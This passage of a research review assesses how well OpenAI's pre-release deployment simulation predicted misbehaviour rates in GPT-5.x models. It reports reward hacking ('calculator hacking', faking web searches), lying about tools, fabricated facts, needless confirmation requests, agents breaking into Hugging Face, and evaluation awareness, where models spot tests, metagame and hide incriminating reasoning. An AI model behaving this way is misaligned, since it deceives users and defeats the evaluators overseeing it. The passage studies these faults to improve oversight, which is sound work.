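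Three of the difficult prompts' six misses are in one category, extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, while the rate in real use went from 0.1 per 100,000 answers to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven, which is a much smaller difference. But those three misses should still count, because a test that every model passes can't show which model is worse. The changes in real use are based on few cases, however, since a rate of 2.0 per 100,000 in a sample of about 200,000 means about four answers.

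### How close the forecast rates were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the three releases. The results for GPT-5.4 varied widely between categories. The figures in this selection are cases per 100,000 answers.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
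|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was impressive, because it predicted a tripling of the rate almost exactly. Overall, though, the simulation did not beat the simple baseline Williams and colleagues had set, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It was more accurate than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did worse on fabricated facts by enough to cancel out its gain on lying about tools, and it also did much worse on calculator hacking.

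The method beat the simple assumption in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where they changed less. This is encouraging because large changes matter most. However, a developer can't identify the 11 categories before release, because the grouping depends on the observed outcomes. If the method forecast a sharp fall in a rate, the developer would have to guess whether the forecast was right or, as with calculator hacking, wrong.

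The comparison with difficult prompts is also weaker than it first looks. The simulation gave better rates than the difficult prompts for GPT-5.4 in six of nine categories, and the difference was just statistically significant. However, the researchers found and corrected two errors in their figures after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, so there is little reason to suspect the researchers of favouring it, but they rightly say that the result no longer counts as confirmation.

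Any single rate is also a simplification, because for the typical category the rate varied more from week to week within one model's release than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web, so a user who asked about the cost of a loan might think it had looked something up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its reward in training without doing what the developers wanted. Calculator hacking had the highest rate of all the misaligned behaviours in the comparison.

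When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, none of its categories covered this behaviour. Williams and colleagues later replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1 writing new replies, and found that their automated audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. This method can therefore reveal a fault even if the old conversations contain no trace of it. But this was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers know of in ChatGPT over these releases, and it was fairly common, so this one success in hindsight is weak evidence that an audit would find the next new fault.

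The forecast for GPT-5.4 was badly wrong. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. That was three times the rate in GPT-5.2, yet anyone who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the users' messages were the same, a perfect simulation would have reproduced the observed rates, apart from chance. For the categories with the largest errors, the replay did not reproduce them. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the cause was a difference between ChatGPT's software and the software they used to generate the answers, and say they have since fixed it. A behaviour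 that depends on the browser tool would be especially sensitive to such a difference.

### What the simulation is too small to see

According to OpenAI, the simulation can't be expected to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. In a service with a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would occur about 5,000 times a day.

A simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling that draws more of the risky conversations. That would help only if evaluators can recognise risky conversations in advance.

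New kinds of misbehaviour must be even more common for an audit to find them reliably. For GPT-5.4, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and assumed they would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They found none, which on that assumption rules out, with 95% confidence, new kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 answers. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, a fault just below that limit could still affect over 28,000 answers a day.

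Old conversations also can't include situations that don't exist yet, such as those created by giving a model a new tool. Some failures don't involve ordinary users. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test, so a replay of ChatGPT conversations would have left out the conditions that led to the attack.

Agents are difficult to simulate even in familiar work. One task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files, and a replay on live systems could cause the harm it is meant to predict. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the results of each command. At first, a model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original run, a copy of the code, past results and read-only access to other services,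 this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Realistic runs don't prove that the failure rates are right, but when Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, most of the misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones.

### A version that outsiders can run

Only OpenAI can replay its users' private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. These conversations are old (April 2023 to May 2024) and mostly short.

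On average, the forecasts missed the rates in real use by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They were still informative, correctly predicting which of two models would show more of a given fault 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that WildChat would also have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the rate seen in real use, even though people wrote its messages more than a year before the model existed. An outsider with access to GPT-5.1 and a suitable judge could therefore have found the behaviour. But in the six categories most closely connected with agents, the errors in the estimates from WildChat were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains hardly any of the long tasks with tools in which such faults occur.

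Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge model raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, presumably because a model's confident answer looks the same whether or not its reasoning expressed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers by asking a judge model to flag misaligned behaviour in the models' answers to 10,000 everyday chat prompts from WildChat. Eleven of these models had published scores from Petri, the automated auditor that invents high-stakes scenarios to draw out misbehaviour. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs, despite using such different prompts.

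They offer two explanations. Everyday faults may predict dangerous ones, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. In the second case, a good Petri score would be weak evidence that a model avoids rare, severe failures, even though the scenarios are meant to find them. Comparing the models only on Petri's most serious failures would help decide between the two explanations, but there may be too few to rank the models clearly.

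### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also mislead if a model notices that it is being tested and behaves differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. To measure this in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was taking an alignment test, and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how people will grade or monitor the model.

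| Source of the conversation | Separate copy calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

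The near-100% figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise these tests when asked. They don't show that it considers whether it is being tested while it works. A mathematics competition is easy to recognise, and the separate copy often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations that it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

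The written reasoning is better evidence, but the 26.80% figure comes almost entirely from one of the 15 tests for scheming. In that test, which concerns sabotage of a safety evaluation, the model mentioned being tested in 43.68% of runs. It never did so in eight of the other tests. Evaluation awareness may therefore distort a few tests severely and barely affect many others, so an average across all the tests can understate the distortion in some and overstate it in others.

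Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Williams and colleagues used a judge model to rate, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming affected the model's decisions. The average was 50.5 in the tests for scheming and 72.7 in those for reward hacking, compared with 0.08 in real use. But these ratings are based on reading the model's reasoning, and an experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could put the same request in a format that looks like an exam and in one that looks like ordinary work, and compare how often the model misbehaves.

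The problem appears to be growing in newer models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

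Evaluation awareness may also become harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. If a model stops writing that it suspects it is being tested, counts of such statements will fall even if the model still suspects it.

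Deployment simulation avoids most of this problem because its conversations are real up to the last message. The problem remains in tests of dangerous situations that seldom or never occur in ordinary use. Developers have to invent those situations, which makes them recognisable as tests.

### Neglect, or missing rates

Developers do test for rare failures. OpenAI's main content test consists of cases that earlier models got wrong, and its automated attackers get many attempts at each model. It says its tests for users under 18 focus on difficult cases and "long-tail risks". If anything, typical behaviour gets less attention, and deployment simulation was partly a response to that.

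The difficult prompts also don't show how common hard cases are, so they don't provide a rate of failure in use, and they cover only faults that someone has already thought of. Sycophancy and calculator hacking were both common enough that an ordinary sample of conversations would contain many examples, but they reached users because no test covered them. Even now, none of the 20 categories in OpenAI's comparison is general flattery, although the audit for new misbehaviour might detect it.

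The published figures allow a rough check of whether the misses systematically make models look safer than they are. For GPT-5.4, the rates estimated from difficult prompts were too low in seven of nine categories. The simulation's forecasts were off by a factor of more than 1.5 in nine of 20 categories, and all nine were too low. Of the 27 content forecasts across the three releases, six were off by a factor of more than two, and all six were too low.

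If the errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, all nine estimates would be too low only once in 512 times. They probably aren't independent, since one difference between the simulation and the live system could lower many of the estimated rates at once. All the figures also come from one company and one family of models. Still, this is the best evidence so far that pre-release estimates tend to be too low, which is the dangerous direction, and it comes from the method that was supposed to be more realistic. If the same bias appears in later releases, OpenAI could correct for it by raising its forecasts.

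None of this evidence covers the rarest failures. The simulation can't measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and extreme-value forecasts can go further only by assuming that unseen prompts resemble those already tested. OpenAI therefore still recommends red teaming and targeted tests for rare but severe failures. Counting these failures in real use is the only direct way to check how often they happen.

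Outsiders can't do that count. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their forecasts in system cards, along with how accurate those forecasts were. If a company gave the expected rate of each fault in one card and the observed rate in the next, readers could see which faults it tends to underestimate.
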